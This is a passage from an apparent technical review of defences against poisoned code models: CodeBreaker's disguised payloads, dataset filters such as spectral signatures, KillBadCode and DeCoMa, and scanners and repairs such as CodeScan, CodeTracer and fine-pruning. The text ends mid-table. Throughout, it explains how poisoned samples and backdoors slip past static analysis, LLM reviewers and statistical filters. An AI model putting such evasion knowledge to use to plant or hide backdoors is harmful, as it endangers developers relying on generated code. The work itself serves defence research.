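CodeBreaker, the attack in Yan and colleagues' paper, uses a language model to rewrite insecure code until detection tools miss the flaw. The code stays disguised when the poisoned model suggests it, so checking the output, which works against TrojanPuzzle, doesn't solve the problem here.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 files, of which 140 were poisoned and 20 were the clean originals of poisoned files. The table shows the Flask results for the 350-million-parameter model. Each figure is the number of prompts, out of 40, that produced at least one insecure answer in ten.

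| Version of the insecure code | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 22 | 21 |
| Disguised against static analysis | 25 | 18 |
| Disguised against GPT-4 | 23 | 19 |

The disguise made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the models trained on disguised code gave an insecure answer to at most one prompt. A 2.7-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable after three passes. With the trigger, it gave insecure answers to 20 prompts for the first disguise and 23 for the second.

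The researchers also tested the disguises on 15 kinds of vulnerability. Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code caught none of the rewritten samples, which is unsurprising because the researchers had used those three tools to select them. CodeQL and SonarCloud are a fairer test because they weren't used in the rewriting. On average, CodeQL caught about 6% of the samples and SonarCloud about 1%. CodeQL's best result was 38%, for a flaw in how programs verify the computers they connect to.

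Language models did somewhat better, even against code disguised more heavily. GPT-3.5 caught 4 of 150 samples and GPT-4 caught 21. In a separate test of 30 vulnerabilities disguised to get past GPT-4, Llama 3 caught one and Gemini Advanced caught five. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so these results are weak evidence of what a language model could catch today.

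GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. Yan and colleagues gave it 40 harmless programs, each using one of two common Python features that can also disguise code. It flagged all 20 programs with the first feature and 13 of the 20 with the second. A developer who removed everything it flagged would lose a lot of legitimate code.

Human reviewers can't be relied on either. In a laboratory study with ten programmers, six of whom had security experience, nine accepted at least one of two insecure suggestions from a poisoned model. One participant who looked more closely was worried about whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.

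The results suggest that reviewers should look for disguise as well as known flaws. Yan and colleagues see some promise in asking a language model whether code has been deliberately obscured, but leave this for future research. This check would also flag code that honest programmers have obscured to prevent copying. Developers can add a tool that the attacker is unlikely to have tested against, since CodeQL and Gemini Advanced each caught some samples that had passed the tools used to prepare them. Provenance checks also help because they don't depend on what the code looks like.

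### What stricter checks cost

Improta's results imply that, at a more realistic poison rate, a filter would discard far more clean files than poisoned ones. If 160 of 80,000 files were poisoned, as in the COVERT experiments, a filter with a recall of 60% would catch 96 of them. With the false positive rate of 7.6% from the clean dataset (91 ÷ 1,200), it would also flag about 6,050 of the 79,840 clean files, or 63 for every poisoned file it caught. The true number might be lower, since Improta's dataset was built to test security and probably contains more security-related code than usual.

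The filter would also leave 64 poisoned files in the training set. That could be enough, since Gao and colleagues' attacks succeeded with only 20.

The clean files that a filter discards may be especially valuable. In Improta's tests, each poisoned sample apparently replaced a secure version of the same code. When 240 secure versions were replaced, Semgrep's false alarms fell from 91 to 38. This implies that Semgrep had flagged 53 of those 240 secure versions (22%), compared with 38 of the other 960 clean samples (4%). Deleting every flagged file would therefore remove many examples that teach a model to do sensitive tasks safely.

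A developer could delete every file containing the insecure Flask call without noticeable loss, because Yan and colleagues found it in only 10 of 432,243 files. The insecure file-sending call is much more common, and it is harmless when the path doesn't come from a user. A rule that also checks where the path comes from would keep more good code but could miss more poison. When Rubel and colleagues used such a rule on plain replacements, it flagged only 1,120 of the 3,200 files, the lowest number for any of the seven vulnerabilities.

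A filter can also discard too much of the dataset to be worth using. Rubel and colleagues tried removing the files with the highest perplexity under a clean model, expecting poisoned code to be less predictable. To catch 80% of the poisoned files, they would have had to discard at least 48% of the dataset.

Removing comments from training data leaves the code intact but can make the model worse. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) found that, with the same amount of training data, a higher density of comments improved code generation. The effect on finding and fixing bugs is less consistent. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that a CodeT5+ model trained with comments reproduced the correct fix exactly in 9.8% of cases when the test code also had comments, but in only 2.8% when the test code had none. Without comments in the test code, training with comments made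 little difference.

In *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025), most models improved when their training data included comments, but some got worse. CodeQwen1.5-7B's score fell from 0.571 to 0.547, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

A developer might avoid much of this harm by removing only comments that contain large blocks of code. This would remove the comments COVERT relies on and keep the short explanations that probably help a model most, but it would also delete old code that programmers commented out for ordinary reasons.

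## Filters that look for statistical outliers

Statistical filters compare the samples in a dataset with one another and remove the outliers, whereas static analysis, text searches and reviewers judge one sample at a time. The defender doesn't have to know what the payload looks like, but the filters work only if poisoned samples differ measurably from clean ones, by more than clean samples differ from one another.

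Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for this difference inside a model trained on the suspect data. KillBadCode and DeCoMa, two newer filters made for code, look for it in the code's text.

### Spectral signatures

A model turns each program it reads into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from that list. If the poisoned samples share a trigger, the model may learn to give them representations that differ from those of clean samples.

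Researchers first used spectral signatures on image classifiers, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi later adapted the method to code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, describe these steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset and record the representation R(xⱼ) of each sample xⱼ.
2. Subtract the average representation, R̄, from each one, so that they are centred on zero.
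3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
4. Give each sample the score τⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − R̄) · v)², its squared projection onto v.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned.

Suppose ten samples each have a representation of two numbers. Eight are clean, four with (−1, 1) and four with (−1, −1), and two are poisoned, both with (4, 0). Both averages are already zero. The squares of the first numbers add up to 40 and those of the second numbers to 8, so v points along the first number. The poisoned samples each score 16 and the clean ones each score 1. A defender who expected two poisoned samples would remove three samples, both poisoned ones and one clean one.

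Now suppose that the clean samples vary more in their second number, which is 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1. The squares of the second numbers add up to 72, so v points along the second number. The clean samples score 9, the poisoned ones score 0, and the filter removes three clean samples. In real code, harmless properties such as a function's length could cause this variation. If the defender uses both directions and adds the squared projections, the poisoned samples score 16 and the clean ones 10, and the filter works again. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that using at least ten directions gave better results on code.

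### How much the settings matter

Le and colleagues tested whether the usual settings, which use ten directions, were the best. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a Python dataset with triggers that were identical in every sample, varied at random, or adapted to the surrounding code. The models summarized code in English rather than generating it, and the payload was a fixed misleading summary. Without a filter, every attack succeeded every time.

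The researchers then filtered the data with 28 combinations of settings. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, used two different models to produce the representations, and removed 10% or 15% of the dataset. After each filtering, they trained a new model and measured how often the attack still worked. At a 1% poison rate, the usual settings stopped all three attacks. The table shows the results at the higher rates.

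| Trigger | 5% poison, usual → best settings | 10% poison, usual → best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every sample | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Varied at random | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Adapted to the code | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

A real defender could not expect to match the results from the best settings, because the researchers found those settings by testing each retrained model with the trigger. The best number of directions also depends on the poison rate, which a defender doesn't know. At a 1% poison rate, the attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions and 97.8% of the time with fewer. The paper recommends fewer directions at higher poison rates, but the differences at those rates were only 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, smaller than the margins of error.

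Some attacks succeeded even when the filter caught nearly all the poisoned samples. At 5% poison, the paper's figures imply that the best settings caught about 97% of the samples with the unchanging trigger, yet that attack still worked 28% of the time. The filter completely stopped the attack with the adapted trigger at a recall of about 94%. The researchers also applied the filter to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at a 1% poison rate. Less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, but the attack with the unchanging trigger still succeeded every time.

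Le and colleagues therefore recommend judging a filter by how clean the remaining data is. Across all their tests, this measure correlated at 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for recall. Some of the advantage probably comes from combining tests with different poison rates. If the poison rate and the number of removed samples are both fixed, the two measures must rank filters in the same order. Yet they report a large gap between the correlations at 5% poison alone (0.57 against −0.05), which is hard to explain.

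### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also starts from a model trained on the suspect data. The defender runs every sample through the model and records the activations, or outputs, of its last hidden layer. The defender then reduces each sample's activations to a few numbers and sorts the samples into two groups.

A common grouping method, k-means, starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The defender then treats the smaller group as poisoned, though in some versions only if the group is below a certain size.

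K-means produces two groups whether or not the data contains poison. Improta ran four versions of activation clustering on a clean dataset of 1,200 samples. With the model CodeT5+, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the samples and another only 1%. A defender who didn't know the dataset was clean would have no obvious way to tell which version was more accurate.

### Poison without a trigger

Improta's main tests used triggerless poison, which changes the completion but not the English description. The table shows the recall of spectral signatures with three models.

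| Poisoned samples | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 10% | 28% | 8% |
| 120 (10%) | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 180 (15%) | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| 240 (20%) | 2% | 25% | 12% |

In most of these tests, the filter flagged about 120 samples, a tenth of the dataset. Deleting a tenth of the samples at random would remove about 10% of the poisoned ones, so only the results with CodeT5+ were clearly better than chance. Even with CodeT5+, when 5% of the samples were poisoned, the filter caught about 17 poisoned samples and flagged about 104 clean ones.

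Much of this failure may come from the choice of representation. The study used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description, but the poison was in the completion, which the encoder doesn't read. CodeT5+ may have done better because the poisoned samples all came from security-related tasks, whose descriptions could differ from the others.

Activation clustering was no more reliable. Its recall sometimes reached 60% to 70%, but usually at least half of the samples it flagged were clean. Improta summarises each filter with an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned and has a maximum of 1. At a 20% poisoning rate, the best scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, compared with 0.70 for Semgrep.

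### KillBadCode and unnatural tokens

Code is so repetitive that even a very simple model can often predict the next token. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this predictability to search for triggers. They are a different group from the designers of CoProtector.

The KillBadCode filter first trains a small model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code to predict each token from the three before it. It then takes each sample in the suspect dataset, deletes one token at a time, and records any drop in the model's average prediction loss on the remaining code. It adds up these drops for each distinct token over the whole dataset, picks the ten tokens with the highest totals, and removes every sample that contains any of them.

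Adding up the reductions across samples is important because ordinary code contains odd tokens too. Suppose deleting an unusual name lowers the loss by 0.5 in a single sample, while deleting a trigger lowers it by 0.01 in each of 1,000 samples. The name has a larger effect in its one sample, but the trigger's total is 10, twenty times the name's. An older filter called ONION, designed for English text, judges each sample separately. In Sun and colleagues' tests on a dataset of faulty code, it caught 25% of the poisoned samples and flagged 69% of the clean ones.

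The researchers tested KillBadCode at a poison rate of 1%, using five ways of poisoning data for each of four tasks: finding defects, recognising duplicate code, searching for code and repairing code. Its recall was 100% in all 20 tests, and its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.4%. The paper gives the average false positive rate as 8.3%, although the 20 results average 6.8%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering missed most of the poison in nearly all the same tests, even though these attacks had triggers.

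One result casts some doubt on KillBadCode's perfect recall. In the code-repair task, a model trained on clean data never wrote the payload. But after KillBadCode had supposedly removed all the poisoned samples from one of the datasets, a model trained on the filtered data still wrote the payload for 15.2% of triggered inputs. This suggests that some poisoned samples remained.

Replacing the small language model with CodeLlama, a larger one, made the filter worse. Recall stayed at 100%, but the false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 92.9%. The researchers think larger models can use the wider context to account for an odd token, so a trigger no longer stands out. The choice of tokenizer mattered even more. Using CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of CodeLlama's reduced average recall on the defect task from 100% to 8%.

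Sun and colleagues also tested KillBadCode against attackers who know how it works and choose more natural-looking triggers. Its average recall was still about 95% to 96%. But KillBadCode doesn't check comments, and because it always picks ten tokens, it will remove some samples even from a clean dataset.

### DeCoMa and unusual pairs

In *DeCoMa*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a filter to remove watermarks such as CoProtector's from code datasets. They treat the person running the filter as an attacker who wants to use protected code without getting caught. Defenders can use the same method to look for malicious backdoors, because watermarks and backdoors both link one feature of the data to another. Five of the DeCoMa researchers later worked on FunPoison.

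DeCoMa first turns code into general templates so it can recognise a pattern even when the names change. For example, `len(kept)` and `len(values)` both become `len(identifier)`. It also splits names into words, so `drop_missing` becomes `drop` and `missing`. It then counts how many samples contain each pair of elements. Both elements come from the code in code completion, while tasks with English text pair an element from the code with one from the text.

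Next, DeCoMa compares each pair's count with those of other pairs that share one of its elements:

z = (count − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average count for those other pairs and the pair itself, and σ is the standard deviation of those counts. For example, if the pairs containing an element have an average count of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a pair that appears in 300 samples has a z-score of 10. DeCoMa calculates a z-score for each of a pair's two elements and flags the pair if both scores are above 3. Some ordinary pairs also score highly, such as `numpy` and its usual abbreviation `np`, so the filter ignores any pair that also stands out in a separate clean dataset. It then removes every sample that contains one of the remaining flagged pairs.

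In the main tests, DeCoMa caught every watermarked sample but also discarded about 37% of the clean ones. It discarded a similar share, 34% to 43%, when the dataset had no watermark. One reason is probably that it compares so many pairs. Even if the counts followed a normal distribution, about one pair in 740 would score above 3 by chance, and DeCoMa removes every sample that contains such a pair.

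Xiao and colleagues call this false positive rate low because CodeT5 performed almost as well after training on the filtered data. The rate may be acceptable for a small model and a dataset with many similar functions, but the average score could hide losses on rare tasks. DeCoMa's recall also fell to 62% in one test where about 0.1% of the samples were watermarked. Its main advantage is speed, since it doesn't need a trained model. It processed 450,000 samples in 17 minutes, while spectral signatures and activation clustering took over 20 hours, including training.

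### How much poison a filter leaves

A filter removes both poisoned and clean samples, so recall alone doesn't determine the new poison rate. Let p be the original poison rate, r the filter's recall and f its false positive rate. A share p(1 − r) of the original dataset is poison that the filter misses, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is clean data that it keeps. The poison rate after filtering is therefore

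p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the FunPoison experiments, Xiao and colleagues tested all four filters. The table shows the results when 10% of the functions were poisoned.

| Filter | Recall | Clean functions discarded | Poison rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8.9% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% |
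| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 8.2% |

The formula reproduces the last column. For KillBadCode, it gives 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.684) = 7.9%. Out of 100,000 functions, KillBadCode would leave 5,900 poisoned ones and discard 21,600 clean ones. DeCoMa would leave 4,600 poisoned ones and discard 38,700 clean ones, so its final poison rate is slightly higher even though it catches more of the poisoned functions.

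KillBadCode's lower poison rate probably makes it the better filter against an attack without a trigger. DeCoMa would be better against a backdoor with a rare trigger, where the number of poisoned samples probably matters more than their share.

Filtering lowers the poison rate only if it removes a larger share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones. With half the functions poisoned, activation clustering caught 15% of the poisoned ones and discarded 65% of the clean ones, which raised the poison rate from 50% to 70.8%. When 1% of the functions were poisoned, it caught only 13% of them. Given these two results, its good result at a 10% poison rate does not justify relying on it.

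KillBadCode and DeCoMa did much worse on FunPoison than in their own papers, most likely because FunPoison doesn't link a trigger to a payload. Its fragments come from thousands of ordinary statements, so no small set of tokens or pairs identifies them. Incorrect use of the filters is less likely, since three of KillBadCode's designers and five of DeCoMa's helped write the FunPoison paper.

Other types of detector did not help either. CodeQL flagged 4.3% of programs in both the clean and the poisoned versions, all for breaking one rule about converting text to numbers. Its eight rules for redundant or unused code flagged nothing. Because its recall and false positive rate were equal, removing the programs it flagged would leave the poison rate unchanged.

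The trained classifier mentioned earlier, which flagged every clean sample, was a version of CodeBERT trained on 100,000 examples. Only 10.4% of its answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues say that half the samples were poisoned, but on an evenly split test set, reversing the classifier's answers would make 89.6% of them correct. The result would make more sense if about a tenth of the test set was poisoned and CodeBERT flagged everything. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a better detector would fail, and Xiao and colleagues do not claim that FunPoison is undetectable.

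A trained detector can do well on the kinds of poison it has seen. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) trained a detector on four attacks, most of which rename variables, and it was 93.5% accurate. They then left each attack out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the missing attack stayed above 92% for three of them but fell to 60.9% for the fourth, even though that attack produces names a person would find suspicious.

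Phantom Transfer (February 2026) also survived every dataset filter that its authors tested, although it planted sentiments and not code.

### Filtering a very large training set

A few poisoned documents are very hard to find in the largest training sets. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, argues that sampling and manual inspection become less effective as datasets grow. It cites the gibberish study's finding about 250 poisoned documents.

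Suppose a training set contains 100 trillion tokens. If its documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones in the gibberish study did, it has about 60 billion documents. A team that read a million of them, chosen at random, would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

An automatic filter with a recall of 99.9% would do much better. On average it would miss 0.25 of the 250 documents, and it would have a 78% chance of catching them all (0.999²⁵⁰). To get about 250 documents through, an attacker would have to poison 250,000, a thousand times as many. Those documents would contain 420 million tokens, which is still only 0.00042% of the training set.

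This calculation depends on several assumptions, including that 250 documents would still be enough in a training set of 100 trillion tokens. That is nearly 400 times the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the gibberish study. A harder payload could also need far more documents, as it did in the agent experiments.

The calculation also assumes that the filter has the same 0.1% chance of missing each document, independently of the others. Real filters tend to catch most of one kind of poison and little of another. KillBadCode caught everything in its own tests but only 41% of FunPoison's samples. An attacker would need only 250 poisoned documents if they were all of a kind the filter misses, but even 250,000 could fail if they were all of a kind it catches.

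Finally, the calculation includes only documents that reach the filter. If 0.13% of planted comments reached this additional filter, as Graf and colleagues estimate for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to plant about 190 million for 250,000 to reach it. That rate may not hold for source code.

Filters also discard clean text that they wrongly flag. A filter with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would discard about 100 billion clean tokens along with the 420 million poisoned ones. At KillBadCode's reported average rate of 8.3%, it would discard 8.3 trillion clean tokens.

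## Testing a trained model and tracing the cause

Filters miss some poisoned samples, and someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. A developer or user can still test the model. If they find a bad completion, the developer can search the training data for its cause and try to repair the model.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because the test prompts don't contain its trigger. HumanEval's short problems also give a model few chances to write insecure web code.

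Rubel and colleagues compared their poisoned CodeGen models with clean ones fine-tuned with the same settings. At 6 billion parameters, the clean model solved 11.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and the poisoned models solved between 11.9% and 12.6%. One of these poisoned models wrote insecure file-handling code in 73% of its completions when the trigger was present. At every model size, the poisoned models' average perplexity on unseen code stayed within 0.01 of the clean model's.

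More test prompts help only if some contain the trigger. One of the triggers in these experiments appeared in 0.13% of the training files. A defender who made test prompts from 1,000 random files would expect one or two to contain it, and those would expose the backdoor only if they also involved the targeted task.

### BAIT and the first token of a payload

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for the payload instead. Poisoned samples teach a model to follow each part of the payload with the next, so a poisoned model given the payload's first token will often write the rest, even without the trigger.

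Guangyu Shen and colleagues built a scanner called BAIT on this observation in 2025. BAIT adds each vocabulary token to a set of clean prompts and looks for a token that makes the model write the same passage for every prompt. It scores a passage by the average probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A score near 1 means the model is almost certain to finish the passage once it has begun.

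BAIT works very well on general language models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's designers tested it on 153 models with six types of attack and got an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The payloads probably made the task easier, because in the tests described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, the models had learned to produce fixed pieces of text.

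Code causes two problems for this approach. A poisoned model may write the same insecure call with a different file name or variable each time, so the completions don't match token for token. Harmless code can also be very predictable. For example, after the word `month`, a clean model may list January, February and so on regardless of the prompt, so BAIT gives the model a high score and raises a false alarm.

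### How CodeScan compares completions

CodeScan, the scanner that Yan and colleagues designed for users who can only send prompts to a model, also tries out possible first tokens. But it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of its exact wording. The defender chooses one type of vulnerability and supplies 20 clean prompts, each of which stops just before a sound model would write secure code. For each token in the vocabulary, CodeScan then does the following:

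1. It adds the token to all 20 prompts and collects completions of up to 60 tokens.
2. It turns each line into a syntax tree, which represents the line's grammatical structure, and replaces variable names, fixed values and arguments with placeholders. `kept = drop_missing(readings)` and `rows = drop_missing(table)` then have the same structure.
3. It groups the completions by the structure of their first line. If one or two groups dominate, it compares the next line within each of them, and continues until the completions diverge.
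4. It rebuilds the shared code, using the most common version of each detail. This matters because a single argument can decide whether a call is secure.
5. It asks a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether this code contains the chosen vulnerability. If so, it flags the model and stops.

In the third step, CodeScan first checks whether the largest group has more than five completions and is at least twice as large as the next. If not, it calculates the entropy of the group sizes, a measure of how evenly the completions are spread:

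H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. H reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K groups are the same size. CodeScan treats the completions as too varied if H is above 85% of this maximum.

Suppose the 20 completions form groups of 12, 4, 2 and 2. The first group is large enough, so CodeScan follows it to the next line. With groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3, no group clearly leads and H is 1.93, which is 96% of its maximum of 2, so the comparison stops. With groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1, H is only 73% of its maximum, so CodeScan follows both large groups.

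### Recognising disguised code

The last step depends on a language model that can recognise insecure code even when an attacker has disguised it. GPT-4 did poorly at this in the 2024 CodeBreaker experiments. Yan and colleagues tested newer models on 300 samples covering 15 types of vulnerability, which they had disguised with CodeBreaker's methods. They first asked each model to find any vulnerabilities, then asked whether the code contained a particular one.

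| Model | Disguised against static analysis: any flaw → named flaw | Disguised against GPT-4: any flaw → named flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% → 67% | 12% → 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% → 100% | 95% → 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Language-model reviewers can therefore now catch far more than the earlier results suggest. But every sample in this test was vulnerable, so the test measured only recall, and a model that flagged all code as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

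The researchers also used GPT-5 to disguise a Flask payload, and GPT-5 mini no longer identified the flaw correctly. CodeScan still recovered the payload when they gave it the first token, but a person had to judge whether the code was insecure. A fully automatic scan could therefore have recovered the payload and still reported the model as clean.

### What CodeScan detected

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters, of which 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six were larger poisoned models, with up to 34 billion parameters. The main tests used the Flask, certificate and server cases described earlier, with poison rates of 1% to 5%.

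The headline result is an average F1 score of about 0.98. This is the measure that Improta used for filters, calculated from recall R and precision P, the share of positive results that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models, but in three of them it identified the wrong code as the payload, and the researchers counted those as errors. They calculated the score from the poisoned models alone. Including the two false alarms on clean models would lower it slightly, to about 0.97.

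Even when the researchers gave BAIT the payload's first token, it recovered the payload in only 36 of the 84 poisoned models (42.9%), while CodeScan recovered it in 82. The next table compares full scans, in which the methods had to find the token themselves within six hours. It also includes BAIT with an added vulnerability check, and the vulnerability check without syntax-tree comparison.

| Method | F1 score: Flask, certificate, server | False alarms on 27 clean models | Average time per poisoned model |
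|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 2 | 58 minutes |
| Vulnerability check alone | 0.91, 0.98, 0.98 | 3 | 176 minutes |
| BAIT with vulnerability check | 0.38, 0.28, 0.27 | 0 | 319 minutes |
| BAIT | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 | 19 | 272 minutes |

The vulnerability check alone was nearly as accurate as CodeScan, which suggests that comparing syntax trees mainly saves time and money. In the certificate case, a successful scan cost about 2 cents in language-model fees with the comparison and $2.68 without it. The researchers gave the other three methods the correct first token if those methods ran out of time, so their scores are somewhat inflated.

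CodeScan also detected the poisoning in all six larger models and in six models poisoned with two other vulnerabilities, unsafe file handling and unsafe YAML loading. When one model had learned three types of flaw, separate scans found all three, although the slowest scan took more than five hours.

CodeScan's false positive rate of 7.4% (2 ÷ 27) is less certain. With only 27 clean models, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 24%. The six-hour time limit may also have lowered the measured rate, because a complete scan would have more chances to raise a false alarm. The reported figures imply that CodeScan spends several seconds on each token, so six hours would cover only a few thousand tokens of a vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands.

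In the server case, the researchers had to make the vulnerability check ignore one common way of accepting connections from every network, because clean models often wrote it too. Without this exception, CodeScan would probably have flagged more clean models. A defender scanning for another vulnerability might need similar exceptions for insecure patterns that models learn from ordinary code.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who knows about CodeScan could choose a poison rate at which the attack works well but the payload is hard to recover. They found no such rate, but they gave CodeScan the correct first token, so the test didn't measure the whole search. In another test, a model had learned three versions of the same flaw, and CodeScan missed one. The missed version was a weak attack, appearing among the first five answers for only 2 of 20 prompts.

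### Unwanted code that is not a vulnerability

CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender must name each type of vulnerability in advance. Checking more types takes longer and causes more false alarms. If each scan of a clean model had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, ten scans would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time.

An unwanted helper function may not introduce any type of vulnerability. Suppose a poisoned model added the unnecessary `copy_values` function from the earlier example to most programs that process lists. CodeScan's structural comparison might detect the repetition, but its vulnerability check would correctly find nothing insecure, so CodeScan would classify the model as clean.

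A defender could instead treat any strongly repeated code as suspicious, but BAIT, which does roughly this, wrongly flagged 19 of the 27 clean models. Asking a language model whether the repeated code is necessary might work better, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

The choice of prompts also limits the search. The models that added a marker line to Linux kernel code did so only when they detected the kernel, so a scan for that line would need prompts containing kernel code, which a defender would have no particular reason to choose. FunPoison's fragments vary so much that there may be no repeated structure to find.

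### Tracing a bad completion with CodeTracer

Gao and colleagues introduced CodeTracer in July 2026. After someone reports a bad completion, it searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write that completion. The developer needs the data, the prompt and the completion, but not the trigger or any records of training.

A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, first writes a structured description of the reported code. This "fingerprint" includes the type of flaw, what the code does, other ways of writing it and the relevant snippet. A second, smaller model then turns the snippet and each function in the training files into lists of numbers, so that CodeTracer can measure how similar they are. Each file gets the score of its most similar function:

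score(file) = max [sim(snippet, f₁), …, sim(snippet, fₙ)]

Here f₁ to fₙ are the functions in the file. If a file has three functions with similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its score is 0.9. The average would be only 0.47, so with averaging CodeTracer could miss one bad function in a long file of harmless ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files, and the language model decides whether each one contains the same unsafe behaviour as the fingerprint.

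Gao and colleagues tested eight attacks, including plain replacement, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and three versions of CodeBreaker, on each of the Flask, certificate and server cases. Every dataset had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, except those for TrojanPuzzle, which had 140 poisoned files. The researchers generated the bad completions by prompting the poisoned models.

CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in these tests and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. In the attacks with 20 poisoned files, that is roughly one to four clean files for each poisoned one. The earlier calculation for a static-analysis filter gave 63 clean files for each poisoned one, because the filter ran without information about which flaw to look for. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files. CodeTracer took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33 for each reported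 completion.

All three stages contributed to the result. In the Flask case, removing the fingerprint raised the miss rate to between 31% and 51%, and replacing the language model's final judgement with simple clustering raised it to between 40% and 85%. CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% when the researchers increased the clean data to 8 million files without adding poisoned files.

The researchers also designed two attacks against CodeTracer, one aimed at the similarity search and one at the language model. CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files in the first attack and 2% in the second, but the researchers tested these attacks only in the Flask case.

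CodeTracer starts from an example, so nobody has to list vulnerability types in advance. This could make it better suited than CodeScan to an unwanted helper function, if someone notices and reports the function. But Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer only on security flaws, and their instructions to the language model are about unsafe behaviour.

Relying on reports is also a serious weakness. In the study by Oh and colleagues, most developers using the poisoned generation tool accepted its insecure code, so a backdoor could be active for a long time before anyone reported it. An attacker could also invent a report to get good code removed. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review reports first.

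CodeTracer also can't show that anyone planted a file deliberately, because it looks for files with the same unsafe behaviour, and some of those could contain honest mistakes. It may be less reliable for a flaw that is common in ordinary code, since files with accidental flaws could take up many of the 500 places.

### Removing the cause and retraining

Once a developer knows which files caused the problem, the most direct repair is to delete them and fine-tune the original model again. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of prompts before tracing. After the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer flagged, no attack succeeded on more than 3%.

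Their paper does not report the repaired models' normal performance. A large drop seems unlikely, because even 72 clean files are only 0.09% of the dataset. The main drawback is probably the second round of fine-tuning. The repair would require far more computation if the poison had entered during pretraining, which they assume was clean.

Someone who has only the finished model can't use this method. They can fine-tune the model further on clean data, but as described earlier, this weakened some backdoors considerably and left others almost intact.

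Tran and colleagues also tried BEEAR on their poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B models. BEEAR is a form of training intended to make a model behave safely even when a trigger is present. It reduced the share of triggered completions with unchecked input only slightly, from 97.6% to 93.4%. The largest reduction was for unsafe database queries, from 72.4% to 57.8%. BEEAR relies on the trigger causing a distinctive change inside the model, and the researchers think their trigger, a formatting style, causes too little change.

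Tran and colleagues also added instructions to write secure code to the prompts for their 32-billion-parameter models, but this changed the rate of vulnerable completions by no more than 0.4 percentage points. SVEN, which steers a model with a specially trained addition to the prompt, lowered the rate to about 20%, but mostly by breaking the code. The share of programs that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. SVEN also lowered a clean model's benchmark score from 78.5% to 66.6%.

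### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning combines fine-tuning on clean data with removing some of the model's neurons, the small computing units that make up its network. A backdoor may depend on neurons that are rarely active on ordinary inputs, so removing them could weaken the backdoor without much effect on the model's normal performance.

Rubel and colleagues ran poisoned models with 350 million parameters on 20,000 clean samples and recorded how active each neuron was. They set the weights of the least active 4% or 8% of neurons to zero, then fine-tuned the models on 3 gigabytes of clean code. The table shows how often single completions contained the insecure code when the trigger was present.

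| Attack and insecure code | Before repair | 4% of neurons pruned | 8% of neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
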